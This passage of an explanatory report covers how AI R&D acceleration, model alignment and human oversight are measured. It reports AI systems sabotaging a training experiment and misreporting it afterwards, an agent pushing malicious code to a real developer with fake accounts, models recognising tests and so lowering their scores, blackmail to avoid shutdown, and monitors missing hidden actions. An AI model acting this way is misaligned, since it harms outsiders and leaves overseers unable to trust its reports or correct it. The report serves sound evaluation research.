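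The capital share is compute costs divided by all R&D spending. A company that spends $3 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 75%. If chip prices rise by half and the company buys the same number, the share goes up to 82%, although AI does no more of the research than before. Chan and colleagues suggest reading the capital share together with the distribution of compute, which can show whether the extra money went to AI agents or to training runs.

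Companies would collect most of this data themselves, and they might understate automation if they feared government intervention. Chan and colleagues therefore want independent groups to check the figures or run the surveys.

### Anthropic's figures on code and experiments

Anthropic has published more of these figures than most developers. In May 2026, Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

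Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if each line were as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone would have more than doubled researchers' effective output under standard economic assumptions. Others at METR disagree. The assumption about quality matters a great deal, because Demirer and colleagues found that programmers who made 2.8 times as many commits produced only 1.3 times as many releases.

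The company also tests Claude on research tasks. In one test, Claude has to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3-fold in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. One would expect AI to do best at this part of research because the goal and the way to measure success are fixed in advance.

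In a more open-ended experiment, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to work on an AI safety problem: how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

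Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

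Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64% figure does not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence because both models faced the same moments, though the judge is a model from the same family and may favour Claude's way of working.

### How Anthropic divides its compute

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed three measurements for AI developers and published its own results for each: how much of AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates its compute. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Benjamin Todd extrapolated the company's data on AI-led research and concluded that Claude would lead research there by mid-2027. That forecast extends a short trend, and the last steps of automation may well take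 longer than the earlier ones.

Anthropic used about 12% of its AI R&D compute for AI-driven R&D and about 6% for safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The 12% measures AI's share of the compute, which can differ from its share of the research. One large training run planned by a person can use more compute than thousands of small experiments planned by agents, so AI could do most of the intellectual work while accounting for little of the compute.

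The 6% is equally hard to interpret. Safety research may need less compute than training does, and some work, such as making a model follow instructions more reliably, could count as either safety or capability. A single week can also be unusual if a big training run starts or finishes during it. The same figures for every week of a year, with fixed definitions, would show whether the company was moving compute towards AI-driven research.

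### METR's trials with programmers

The most direct way to measure the speed-up from AI is a randomised trial. METR ran one in 2025 with experienced open-source programmers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could, although they believed AI had made them faster.

That result is out of date because it concerned the models of early 2025. METR ran a follow-up, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed programmers up materially. But the method had become unreliable, for two reasons.

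One problem was that some programmers declined to take part in METR's trial, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to help and did not want to risk working without it. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, for a true saving of 25%. If she withholds those five, the measured saving is zero. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data suggested.

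The other was parallel work. If a programmer sets three agents to work on three tasks and all of them finish after two hours, each task is timed at two hours. The programmer has spent only 40 minutes per task, or less if they also answered emails in the meantime.

### What staff surveys can show

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

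Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on one natural reading, this claim means Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to swap it for employees who could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. According to the essay, a speed-up of that size is very unlikely. By the formula above, AI would have to take over tasks that used to fill at least 75% of researchers' time, even if it did them instantly.

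METR's 2025 trial is a good reason not to take such answers at face value, because its participants were wrong even about whether AI helped or hurt. Anthropic's researchers may not be wrong in the same direction, since they use far stronger models and know them well. Subtracting the trial's error from a survey's results would not reliably correct them, because the error may differ between groups and change over time. Chan and colleagues point out that new tools can impress people at first, and that people later expect more before they call something a real boost.

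METR (2026) made similar criticisms of an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR thought the results were little evidence about the level of risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic framed them, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. A reported speed-up is therefore mainly a reason to look at measured output, and its exact size deserves little weight.

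### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR tried to measure the acceleration at Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute, staffing and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

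METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch's index:

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2× (1.3× or 3× would not surprise it) |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
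| AECI, across other choices of method | 1.1–2.9× |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4× |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate Anthropic's later gains, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding recent unreleased models makes that harder to believe and raises an earlier estimate of about 1.7× to 1.9×. All these ratios assume that a point on the index means the same amount of progress at every level, which nobody has established.

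The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Research also depends on judgement, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude is still much weaker at choosing goals than at running well-specified experiments. Its models could therefore be improving twice as fast at the tasks in the index but more slowly at choosing what to research. Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so this difference could be hard to detect.

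### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, with substantial uncertainty, and thinks other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's headline figure compares the current pace of progress with the earlier pace, not with what the pace would be without AI. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would have run at 1.2 times its old pace. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, rather than twice as fast.

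Even so, AI would have to be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. Progress comes from both more compute and better methods. If each supplied half of the old pace, and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total:

$$0.5 + 3 \times 0.5 = 2$$

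Better methods in turn need both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates a 4-fold to 9-fold increase for this step. She then raises the estimate to roughly 10-fold because the easiest improvements run out sooner when research moves faster, and she calls this figure very uncertain.

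Cotra notes that this estimate is close to the speed-up of about 12-fold that Anthropic's staff have informally reported. The agreement is weak support, because the calculation could easily have given 4 or 20 and the reports have all the problems of a survey. A 10-fold speed-up would also mean that people spend at most a tenth of their former time on a given piece of research. If they spend more than that, either progress has not doubled or AI helps in some way the calculation leaves out, such as by choosing experiments that waste less compute.

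### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where they depended on redacted material. METR said much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

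Outsiders can therefore examine the calculation based on AECI, but not METR's reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI, because Anthropic redacted those too. METR's conclusion is still considerably better evidence than a company's own statement, because METR saw the data and had no obvious reason to exaggerate. But outsiders cannot check whether another interpretation would fit the data equally well.

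In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not doubled its pace. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a factor of two in the private version and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

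Anthropic's safety policy uses twofold acceleration as a warning threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so they are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

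## Measuring alignment

AI agents that do much of a company's research could also sabotage it, so developers need to know whether their models do what people intend. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including staying within the limits people give it. Reliability is hard to measure because it includes how the model acts in situations that nobody has tested and when nobody is watching.

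### What testers can observe

Testers can score only what a model does in a sample of situations while they are watching. The model's written reasoning offers some evidence of why it acted, but may omit what drove the decision.

One genuine success is enough to prove that a model has a capability, but a thousand instances of good behavior don't prove that it is aligned, because the next situation may differ in some way that matters. A single clear failure is more informative. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* says that testing whether models will misbehave is a significantly harder scientific problem than testing what they can do.

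Most alignment scores are failure rates, which measure how often a model deceives people, exploits a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task (reward hacking), or acts outside its permissions. A model can improve on one of these rates without improving on the others. The table compares Claude Mythos Preview with the older Opus 4.6. The first two rows are Failure First's tabulation of results from Anthropic's system card, the safety document that accompanies a model. The last row is from UK AISI, which tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way.

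| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions in production systems | 0.8% | 8.2% |
| Hacking in tasks done through a graphical interface | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Continuing sabotage | 7% | 3% |

Mythos Preview did better on two tests and worse on one. Whether it was better aligned depends on how much each kind of failure matters, which the failure rates don't measure.

### From a scenario to a rate

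Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates much of this testing. One AI model, the auditor, simulates the people and computer systems that the model under test interacts with. Another model, the judge, then reads the transcript and classifies what happened.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to test for sabotage in a fictional scenario at an AI company. A research agent has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The project lead has overruled the agent and restricted its right to post messages. The agent then finds that the training program will load any file with the right name, without checking its contents.

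In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro swapped in a file of zeros, so the training removed nothing. It reported that the run had gone well, and admitted the swap only when the project lead asked directly about local changes. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and had GPT-5.5 judge the transcripts. Some of the results:

| Model | Secret sabotage | Unauthorised but disclosed intervention |
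|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

A model's failure rate can vary greatly depending on which behaviours count as failures. Opus 4.6 has a failure rate of 0% if only secret sabotage counts, and 65% if any unauthorised intervention does.

The result of 20 runs can also differ a lot from the true rate by chance. Under the method Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars, 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of 34% to 74%, and 0 out of 20 with a true rate of up to 16%. They say that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank models. The error bars don't account for mistakes by the judge.

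A bigger problem for comparisons is that the researchers were looking for failures, and they adjusted this scenario mainly while testing Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Another model's low rate may only mean that nobody looked as hard for its failures. The result is good evidence that Gemini will sabotage this experiment repeatedly, but very weak evidence of how often it sabotages real ones.

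### Separating honesty from accuracy

A model's false statement may be a lie or a mistake. MASK, a 2025 benchmark, distinguishes the two by first using neutral questions to establish what the model believes, then prompting it with a reason to say something else. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) cites MASK as a measure of deception.

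The MASK benchmark scores accuracy by comparing a model's answer under neutral questioning with the facts, and honesty by comparing that answer with what the model says under pressure. For example, a model might say under neutral questioning that a company's ferries failed a safety inspection, but tell a passenger that they passed when playing the company's press officer. A model that wrongly believed the ferries had passed, and said so both times, would be inaccurate but honest. In MASK's tests of a range of models, larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

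The method relies on the neutral answer being what the model believes. But models sometimes answer differently when a question is reworded, for no apparent reason, so some of what looks like lying could be inconsistency.

### What no failures in a thousand trials means

The most serious failures should be rare, which makes them hard to measure. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

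$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without a failure | Highest compatible rate | Failures in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

A thousand clean trials therefore can't rule out 30,000 failures in ten million uses. The true number may be far lower, or zero.

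The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose one use in 10,000 puts a model in a situation where it has a 10% chance of doing something dangerous. A thousand ordinary conversations would probably include no such situation, but ten million uses would include about a thousand, with about 100 failures. Testers can look for dangerous situations deliberately, as Lynch and colleagues did, but to estimate a rate for real use they also need to know how often those situations arise. Tests may differ from real use in other ways, such as compute. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of nearly 200 researchers, mentions evaluations that run on a fraction of the compute used in deployment.

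A judge's mistakes matter more as failures become rarer. If a model misbehaves in 10 of 10,000 runs, and the judge catches all 10 but also wrongly flags 1% of the good runs, the judge will report about 110 failures. People can recheck those 110, but they are unlikely to find failures that a judge has missed.

Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million would give a tiny but meaningless failure rate, because in most of those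 transcripts Claude had no opportunity to break into anything.

### The attack on a real developer

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After failing by permitted means, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the software project of a real developer who had no connection to the exercise. It then used fake accounts to press for approval. The developer never accepted the code, and UK AISI found no real harm.

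Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. Across all seven models in the exercise, the figure was 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. The exercise allowed internet access and ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, so neither percentage is an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation for UK AISI. On long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's record of its work with a summary. The researchers stopped Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code and edited the summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four pieces added, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked,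 that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. It still attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 would have scored well on a test that only asked it about the attack. Five other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also often attacked after seeing the kind of evidence that led them to say an attack would do harm. Questionnaires about ethics are therefore poor evidence of what an agent will do in the middle of a long task.

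Mythos 5's reasoning often justified its actions on the grounds that the developer was simulated. One stated reason was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool, but a human programmer who uses such a tool would have that file too. All the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". Such reasoning can also mislead graders. In a similar incident, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the reasoning made the actions look acceptable.

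### Better behaviour or better recognition of tests

To find out how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues used Petri to run eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Each began after earlier attempts had failed. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it held back:

| Model | Attempted attacks | Main reason for holding back |
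|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so it might attack if the job were easier. The zeros are also uncertain. Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3% implies about 300 runs or more. If Opus 5.5 had 300 independent runs, its true rate on such exercises could be up to 1%. If repeated runs of the same exercise tend to end the same way, those 300 runs are closer to 100 independent trials, and the true rate could be up to 3%.

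Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. This is evaluation awareness, and it makes a falling rate ambiguous. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, which happens in a share a of runs, and misbehaves at a rate r in the rest. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = (1 - a)\,r$$

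With r at 60%, a model that recognises 90% of tests will score 6%, even though its behaviour in situations it takes to be real hasn't improved. For recognition alone to explain Opus 5's 1%, it would have to recognise about 98% of the tests, which is high but not absurd. When the researchers asked afterwards what an exercise was for, even Mythos 5 identified an alignment test 45% of the time, and some other models did so much more often.

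Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the fall, according to XenoSpectrum. The newer models mostly gave scope or harm as their reason for refusing an attack, which is some evidence for this. But a model that refused in order to pass a suspected test would give the same reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit the improvement to alignment.

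Awareness can also raise a rate, because a model that thinks the whole environment is fake may see no harm in attacking it. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate how often it would do the same on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat such failures as important evidence. Mythos 5, after all, said its target was simulated when it was attacking a real person.

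*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Mythos Preview considered that it might be in a test, without writing this down, in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The rate was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown, where wrongly judging a model safe would do the most harm.

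One partial check is to compare runs of the same model with and without signs of awareness. In Lynch and colleagues' sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the experiment in 7 of the 12 runs in which it voiced suspicion and 4 of the 8 in which it did not. These rates are similar, but with so few runs, only a very large difference would be detectable.

### Safety scores that track capability

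In their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues objected that many safety benchmarks largely measure general capability. They estimated each model's capability from its results on standard benchmarks, then checked how closely its safety scores correlated with it. Many correlated strongly, including scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. A developer could therefore train a more capable model and report its higher scores as progress on safety. Scores on other tests, such as those for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), did not improve with capability in this way.

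Desai and colleagues' finding about the bias benchmark BBQ suggests that the problem persists. But safety scores can also change independently of general capability. Chen and colleagues had AI agents develop training methods against ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods substantially reduced the failures while largely preserving general capability. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained on, to Petri audits, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. This is fairly good evidence that the training changed more than the answers to particular questions. Each training run took only about half an hour on one chip, so a developer can easily improve a published safety score.

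In UK AISI's exercises, more capable models sometimes scored worse. Attack rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because stronger models can overcome more of the practical obstacles. But recognising a test is also a capability, and it lowers the measured rate. A stronger model can therefore look more or less aligned for reasons unrelated to its aims.

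### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic combines many such measurements into an overall judgement in its *Risk Report* (2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report, notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from any such misalignment. Its case against hidden misalignment draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and alignment tests. Using four lines of evidence strengthens the case, but less so if evaluation awareness has distorted several of them.

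In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

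They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and the methods would give a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If they would also give that verdict 10% of the time when the risk is high, a "low" verdict reduces the chance of high risk to about 1%. If they would give it 60% of the time when the risk is high, the chance falls only to about 7%.

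METR's review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. An argument based on limited capability also stops holding as models improve. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a hidden task without a monitor noticing. According to Failure First's table, Mythos Preview succeeded 4% to 5% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for Opus 4.6. In its earlier study of four AI companies, METR found that agents could plausibly start a small operation without permission but not hide a large one from an active investigation. It expected more robust operations to become substantially more plausible within months. METR gave little weight to propensity benchmarks in that study and relied more on incidents, including those in companies' own use.

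### Comparing years and companies

No published alignment score yet supports a trend line like those for capability. Old tests lose their value once developers have trained models against the behaviour being tested. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on scenarios from 2025 in which models blackmailed a user to avoid shutdown, but Lynch and colleagues still found other failures when they wrote new scenarios. New tests have no earlier results for comparison, and both old and new tests become harder to interpret as models get better at recognising them.

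Companies also want different behavior from their models. Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed descriptions of how their models should behave, while Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini, as Lynch and colleagues point out. An agent that halts an experiment on ethical grounds might be following one company's rules and breaking another's. Two companies' system cards also usually rely on different scenarios and judges, so a 2% deception rate in one and a 4% rate in the other are very weak evidence that the first model is more honest.

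The best comparisons come from testing several models at the same time with the same scenarios, tools and judge, as UK AISI did. The gap between Mythos 5's 60% and Opus 4.8's 8% is too large to be due to chance, though Opus 4.8 often ran out of context and might have attacked more in longer runs. Testers could compare models across years by running old models on each new set of private scenarios. That would remove the differences between tests, but a newer model could still score better by recognising more of the scenarios as tests.

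## Measuring human control

Human control is people's ability to understand, direct, correct and stop AI systems. It differs from alignment because a model can behave well without anyone controlling it, and a company may be able to control a model that behaves badly.

Much of the ability to control an AI system depends on the organisation that runs it. Suppose two hospitals use the same AI agent to order medicines. In the first, a pharmacist approves every order above €1,000, and three people on each shift know how to suspend the agent's account. In the second, orders go straight to the supplier, and the only person who knew the administrator password has left. A test of the model would give both hospitals the same result, but only the first could stop a bad order. Such procedures work less well if the model ignores instructions or hides what it has done. Indicators of control therefore have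 to cover staff, permissions and reviews as well as the model's behaviour.

### The oversight gap

Chan and colleagues study control over AI research, which they call oversight. People have oversight to the extent that they understand the research process and use that understanding to steer it, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. Three quantities are easy to confuse:

- Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs.
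- Oversight capacity is how much an organisation could provide with its expertise, staff time and monitoring tools.
- Achieved oversight is how much it does provide.

The oversight gap is the difference between what the process needs and what it gets:

$$\text{oversight gap} = \text{oversight demand} - \text{achieved oversight}$$

The formula excludes capacity because an organisation may not use all of it. A company with enough engineers to check every change might still skip checks to save money.

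Suppose AI agents at a company write 1,000 code changes a week, and people review 500 of them. A year later, better tools let the reviewers check 1,000 changes a week, but the agents write 5,000.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Changes written by AI | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Changes reviewed | 500 | 1,000 |
| Coverage | 50% | 20% |
| Changes that nobody reviewed | 500 | 4,000 |

The company could truthfully announce that it had doubled its reviews. But if every change needs a review, the gap has grown eightfold.

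Some changes may not need a review. If 2% of the changes contained a serious error in the first year and only 0.25% in the second, about ten serious errors a week would go unreviewed in both years. Chan and colleagues consider only what would raise or lower demand, not its absolute level, because people disagree about how much productivity to give up for safety. The gap therefore has no agreed unit, and its indicators can at best show whether it is widening.

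Automating research could widen or narrow the gap. Researchers who no longer write code have more time to check it. Agents also leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept. But researchers who stop writing code may lose the close knowledge they need to spot errors, and the company may employ fewer of them. Faster progress also makes each decision more consequential. Chan and colleagues do not estimate the size of these effects, so their framework can't be used to predict which way the gap will move.

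### Decisions, permissions and errors

One of Chan and colleagues' oversight metrics is a survey about high-stakes decisions, such as starting a large training run, dividing computing power between teams or releasing a model. A company could add the questions to its existing approval process for these decisions. Staff would report whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation they adopted with little change, and how they checked its work. Heavier AI involvement raises the demand for oversight, because a mistake would do more damage.

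The answers are subjective, and researchers may play down AI's role to protect their reputations. The answers can also be ambiguous. A manager who adopts 95% of an AI system's recommendations may have checked each one and found it sound, or may have stopped reading them.

Another metric is a list of what AI has permission to do, and with how much human review. For example, an agent might be free to edit test code, need one person's approval to change a live product, and have no permission to start a training run. Such a list is fairly easy to compile because companies have to make these decisions anyway, and comparing this year's list with last year's shows whether agents have gained freedom. But practice may differ from the listed rules. Exceptions may be easy to get, and an engineer may approve a request after two seconds. A longer list of permissions can also be reasonable if agents have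 become more reliable.

Neither the survey nor the list shows whether review catches errors. For that, Chan and colleagues propose retrospective checks. The company takes a random sample of AI's finished work, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. It records what kind of review each item had, what defects people found, how serious they were and when they came to light. It can then estimate

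$$\text{share caught} = \frac{\text{defects found during review}}{\text{all defects}}$$

Suppose reviewers find 40 defects in a sample, and another 10 turn up after release. The reviewers appear to have caught 80% of the defects, but if 30 more are still hidden, they caught 50%. Recent work tends to look better than it is because its defects have had less time to surface, so a fair comparison gives every sample the same follow-up period.

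Comparing reviewed work with unreviewed work can mislead too. If engineers send their riskiest changes to review, those changes may contain more defects than the others, making review look useless or even harmful. Companies may disagree about what counts as a defect, especially in a scientific paper. Chan and colleagues warn that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors. They rank these retrospective checks as the most laborious of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies, but the results would be the best evidence of whether review works.

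None of Chan and colleagues' 14 metrics directly tests whether a company could stop its agents. An unannounced drill might, with managers telling staff to halt every agent on one system and timing how long it takes.

### Anthropic's oversight figures

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how well it oversees the agents on its own systems. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that agents now pass dozens of separate tasks on to other agents. One instruction can therefore set off far more activity than the person who gave it could follow.

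Anthropic's three oversight measures are coverage, which is the share of agents' actions that pass through a monitor, review latency, which is how long review takes, and the escalation rate, which concerns how often monitoring leads to further action. 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, lists these values for August 2026:

| What Anthropic counted | Value |
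|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% |
| Actions blocked | 0.002% |
| Human reviews | About 50 a week |

About 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's busiest internal platform alone, so software must do nearly all of the monitoring. If each agent took one action a minute around the clock, that would be about 300 million actions a week. The system would block about 6,000 of them, and people would carry out 50 reviews. One review may cover many actions, but people never see most of what the agents do.

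Full coverage rules out one kind of failure, in which an agent does something harmful where no monitor is running. It is no evidence that the monitor recognises harmful actions. The share of harmful actions caught is the coverage multiplied by the detection rate:

| Coverage | Detection rate | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 90% | 54% |
| 100% | 40% | 40% |

A company with 60% coverage and a good monitor would catch more than a company with 100% coverage and a poor one.

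The share of blocked actions has the same problem. A rate of 0.002% is one action in 50,000. Harmful actions may be that rare, or they may be ten times as common, with the monitor catching only a tenth of them. They could also be rarer, if some blocked actions were harmless.

박정환 notes that outsiders would need to know how often the monitor detects known misbehaviour, and that an independent red team would have to test this by simulating misbehaviour. METR has done some of this work. One of its staff spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring, with results published in March 2026. In October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. Both tests found several new vulnerabilities.

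The tests are strong evidence that neither company's monitoring was complete, but weaker evidence of how much it missed, because the number of vulnerabilities people find depends on how long and how skilfully they look. Anthropic has also had time to fix its problems since March. It plans to host evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and says they will monitor metrics such as these. The coverage figure would be much more informative if those evaluators also measured a detection rate.

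### How long agents work alone

Another approach is to measure how much freedom people give agents in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed data from late 2025 and early 2026, including sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn in these sessions lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

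The median turn stayed close to 45 seconds, but the length of the longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

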